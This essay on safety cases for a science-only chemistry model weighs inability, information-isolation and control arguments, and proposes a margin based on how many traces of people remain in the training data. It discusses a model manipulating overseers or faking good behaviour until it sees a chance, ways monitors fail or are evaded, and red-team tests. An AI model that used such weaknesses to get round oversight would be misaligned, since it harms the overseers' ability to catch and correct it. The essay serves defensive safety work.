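In 2024 Goemans and colleagues observed that developers largely relied on inability arguments, explicitly or implicitly. AISI considered arguments from capability tests sufficient for the models of that time, which lacked the abilities needed for the most severe risks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that such arguments would become less important as systems crossed dangerous thresholds. Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could no longer rule out a dangerous capability.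 *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends the prediction to manipulation. It argues that inability arguments will fail for sufficiently advanced systems, and that control arguments become hard to justify once a system manipulates people about as well as human experts do.

The developers of a science-only model hope to keep arguing that it is unable to manipulate people, even as it gets better at chemistry.

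Developers of general models have instead proposed measures that assume the model may be capable of harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a frontier run can continue with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover training models to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring them, and apply to reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers would review each safety case and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure these measures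 would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would greatly improve on current practice.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. A safety case for a science-only model would have to start early anyway, because the developers make their most important decision when they choose the training data.

### Keeping a model off a network and keeping information out of it

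In this debate, "isolation" can mean either sandboxing a model or keeping knowledge out of it. Clymer and colleagues use the word for sandboxing, in which a system can affect the world only through a few well-monitored channels. They discuss keeping knowledge out under "unlearning", in which developers filter the training data or erase facts afterwards, then regularly check whether the model has relearned them.

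A model can have either kind of isolation without the other. The chemistry company could train a model on millions of English papers and run it on a computer with no network connection, and the model would still know a lot about people. Or it could train a model only on molecules and offer it to the public online, where users could paste in emails about their colleagues.

Network isolation protects information isolation, because a model that reached the internet could find any amount of human text. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a breach during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached Hugging Face's production infrastructure. OpenAI has since decided to train its frontier models without live internet access, but it concludes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that developers shouldn't rely on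 sandboxing alone. A safety case for a science-only model therefore can't assume that the network barrier will hold.

The company could make four claims about the information in its model, from strongest to weakest. We can assess each one by assuming a strong form of representational convergence, in which two networks that learn the same thing represent it in much the same way.

### "The data contained no material about people"

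Convergence does not affect this claim, which is about the data rather than what a network learns from them. But the claim is almost certainly false for any large scientific dataset. One surname in an operator field is enough to make it false, as is a collection of molecules that reflects the habits of the laboratories that made them.

The company could instead claim an upper limit on the amount of material about people, and support it with an audit. Suppose it plants 1,000 invented names and comments in the data before cleaning, and the filter finds 990 of them. If the filter also removes 100,000 real traces, and real traces are as easy to find as the planted ones, about 1,000 real ones remain. An auditor can check this figure by planting different traces. The estimate doesn't cover kinds of trace that nobody thought to plant, such as the two quiet days in every seven.

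Even a perfectly clean dataset would control only what the model learns in training. If the company later gives the model live instrument logs, it has to clean those too.

### "The model has formed no concepts about people"

Convergence makes this claim harder to defend. If the working week helps to predict the instrument logs, the model will tend to represent it, and under strong convergence it would arrange that representation much as a language model does. The claim holds only if the data contain too few such traces, or if the traces are too weakly linked to what the model predicts, for training to produce such a representation.

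The best evidence would be a search that finds no features tracking the columns the company removed, together with a high detection rate for planted traces. Clymer and colleagues warn that when an argument relies on reading a model's internals, the tools may lack the necessary resolution. They also point out that proving a model lacks a capability is much harder than proving it has one, which developers can do by demonstrating it.

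A single feature could refute the claim if it tracked whether an operator was present, regardless of the time of day or the chemistry, and passed the usual checks for chance matches.

The company may not need such a broad claim. Clymer and colleagues describe a narrower argument, that a model lacks the knowledge and abilities it would need to fake good behaviour while waiting for a chance to misbehave. To do this, a model would have to understand that it is an AI system and that people will shut it down if it behaves badly. It would also have to plan around this and reliably distinguish real opportunities from tests. A model trained on molecules and voltages has little data that could teach it that anyone might shut it down.

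The model may be closer to recognising an opportunity, since it could learn from the restart times roughly when people respond slowly. The narrower argument would still hold as long as the model didn't know it had anything to hide.

### "The model could not connect its concepts to human ones"

Here the company accepts that the model will encounter a few traces of people, but claims that these traces won't be enough for it to link its concepts to human ones. Strong convergence makes it more likely that a translation map exists wherever the model has learned something about people, so the company has to argue that the model can't recover the map from those traces.

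A limited version of the isolation claim still holds for a model trained only on structures and measurements, because it has no human text with which to translate its representations into human concepts. The claim would be hard to defend for a model trained on papers and code.

The company would need results from dose tests on copies of the model. The claim would fail if a copy passed at a dose no higher than the amount of human text left in the real data.

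Goemans and colleagues call it "substitution" when developers replace a claim they can't test directly with a similar one they can. The company would replace "the model can't connect its concepts to human ones" with "the model can't answer the test questions", and would have to argue separately that the questions represent the links that matter. Recognising a Sunday, for example, may be much easier or harder than recognising that an inspector is in a hurry.

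A weak version of the claim might read:

> We trained the model only on scientific data. If it encounters a few traces of people, it cannot connect them to anything, so it cannot manipulate its overseers.

With invented results, a corrected version would read:

> We trained the model on 50 billion tokens of molecular structures and instrument records. From our audit, we estimate that fewer than 50,000 tokens of text about people remain in that data. The audit found 99% of the traces we planted. We also trained copies of the same size on data that included 5 million tokens of such text. On questions about people, these copies did no better with 1,000 correct anchors than with 1,000 shuffled ones. A copy trained on both science and ordinary text answered the same questions well. We therefore claim that the traces we know of are too few for this model to connect its concepts to the human concepts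 we tested. The claim applies only while the model has no tools, no network access and no further training, and while we filter its inputs as we filtered its training data. It does not cover patterns in operators' behaviour that the model could learn from its logs without any human concepts, so we monitor for those separately.

The corrected version no longer includes the conclusion that the model can't manipulate anyone, because some harmful uses don't require a translation map. The company also has to renew the claim whenever it gives the model a new tool or a new kind of input.

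### "Overseers would notice in time"

The weakest claim is that the model might make the connection, but overseers would catch it if it did. This is a control argument, and strong convergence strengthens it, because the more closely the model's concepts about people resemble human ones, the easier they should be for overseers to recognise.

To support the claim, the company has to say what overseers would notice, how quickly, and what they would do next. OpenAI has published targets of this kind for a different danger. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, the responsible teams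 are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers.

OpenAI's investigators look for events such as unauthorised access and data theft. A new concept about people may cause no such event, so the chemistry company would need to decide when to worry. Learning the restart rates from live logs would take a few hundred faults from each period, which could be months of records, so a weekly check might be early enough. If the model reads English, a user who pastes a description of the inspectors into a prompt could change what it can do within seconds, so even a 30-minute alert might come after the model's answer.

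Repeated checks also help less than they would if they failed independently. A search that misses a concept because the concept isn't encoded as a single direction will probably miss it again when repeated. If each check catches a concept 90% of the time, three independent checks would all miss it only one time in a thousand, but in the worst case three checks miss it one time in ten, as often as a single check does.

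A red team could test the claim by training copies of the model to have hidden knowledge of people and checking whether overseers find it within the promised time. One serious miss would refute the claim for that kind of knowledge. AISI points out that a red team's failure to break a safeguard is evidence only if there is reason to believe the team was capable and had an incentive to succeed.

If the chemistry company responds to an alarm by adjusting the model until the alarm stops, it may end up with a model on which the alarm no longer works. To avoid a similar problem, OpenAI's guidelines state that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, The Indian Express reports, because a model graded on its reasoning might learn to evade the monitors that read it. The equivalent precaution for the chemistry company would be to find the trace that caused the alarm, remove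 it, and train again from a clean starting point.

If a claim about recovery and the overseers both rely on the same list of traces, the overseers can't fully make up for a mistake in the claim. For example, if nobody thought of the building's weekend cooling as a sign of people, the audit wouldn't have counted it and the monitor wouldn't check for it.

### A limit on traces as a safety margin

Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers show a margin of safety, meaning that a system is far from having the dangerous capability and hasn't just failed to reach it. They suggest measuring this with easier versions of the dangerous task. A science-only model offers another possible measure, the amount of human material in its data. If *D* is the most that could remain after cleaning, and *D*\* is the smallest amount at which test copies begin to connect their concepts to human ones, the margin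 is

*D*\* / *D*.

In the corrected claim above, *D* is 50,000 tokens, and copies trained with 5 million tokens still failed. *D*\* is therefore above 5 million, and the margin is more than 100. A regulator could require a margin of at least 100 and refuse to permit training on any dataset that exceeds the resulting limit. Like the load limit on a bridge, this limit would leave room for errors in the audit and for models that are somewhat better than the test copies.

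Nobody can set this limit today, because nobody has measured *D*\* for a science-only model. The closest evidence comes from relearning in filtered language models, which took from about 100,000 tokens for Glarou and Jaggi's model to more than 300 million for O'Brien and colleagues' models. The studies measured different skills, and all of the models had already learned English, so we can't use either figure to estimate how much data a model of molecules would need.

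Tokens may also be the wrong unit. A thousand records with the same surname might teach a model less than one comment describing what that person does. Traces such as the timing of restarts contain no human text, so they would count as zero. A sensible limit would probably have separate values for language, for labels such as names and dates, and for records of behaviour. It would also need a rule for combinations, such as a name that appears in both an operator field and a comment.

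The limit might also have to be lower for stronger models. Scrambling some of the remaining traces might raise *D*\*, but its effect would need testing too.

Until someone runs those tests, a developer can report its own estimate of *D* and commit to lowering it, but can't honestly say that the amount left is safe.

### Whether the claim is worth making

Defenders of isolation can say that a safety measure can be useful without being permanent or complete. Even a very capable model can't guess a staff list that it has never processed. Clymer and colleagues similarly argue that some cyberattacks may be impossible without certain knowledge of the target server, however capable the system is. They therefore rate removing knowledge as an approach that scales well to powerful AI.

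A model that starts with no knowledge of its overseers also gives them more time, because it has to collect that knowledge from logs or prompts, and they can watch for it as it accumulates. Clymer and colleagues count private knowledge of the safeguards among a red team's main advantages over the system it tests. Information isolation helps keep that knowledge private, at least until someone describes the safeguards in a prompt. It also partly preserves the independent audits that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted.

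Critics can answer that the most worrying skills don't depend on a list of facts. Clymer and colleagues give persuasion as an example, and they suspect that developers may not be able to remove such skills without damaging a model's general reasoning. They therefore rate knowledge removal as moderately strong at best and say that developers must combine it with other arguments.

A safety case can also give false assurance. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, raises the concern that asking people to argue for safety encourages motivated reasoning. The phrase "trained only on science" is especially tempting here because it sounds like a fact about what the model can do, but it describes only the data. Clymer replies in the same discussion that most of the value of safety cases will come from making researchers think more clearly. Clymer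 and colleagues also propose that regulators review every safety case alongside a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. For the chemistry company, the risk case could start with the restart times.

Critics are right that a safety case shouldn't rest on isolation alone, but isolation can still reduce risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that monitoring misses 10% of dangerous attempts, and that isolation makes an attempt half as likely without affecting the monitoring. Isolation then halves the remaining risk. But if this reassures the developer enough to cut back on monitoring, which then misses 30% of attempts, the risk is 50% higher than with the original monitoring and no isolation. The value of isolation therefore depends partly on whether it leads developers to weaken other safeguards.

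How much a company gives up also depends on the model. A company that predicts the properties of crystals already trains on structures and energies, so it loses very little by leaving people out of the data, and the claim about recovery is most plausible here. A company that wants an AI scientist to read papers and answer questions in English would have to give up much of the product to make the same claim. If it keeps the papers, it can still claim to have removed particular facts, such as its staff list and the design of its monitoring, but not that the model has nothing to connect its concepts to.
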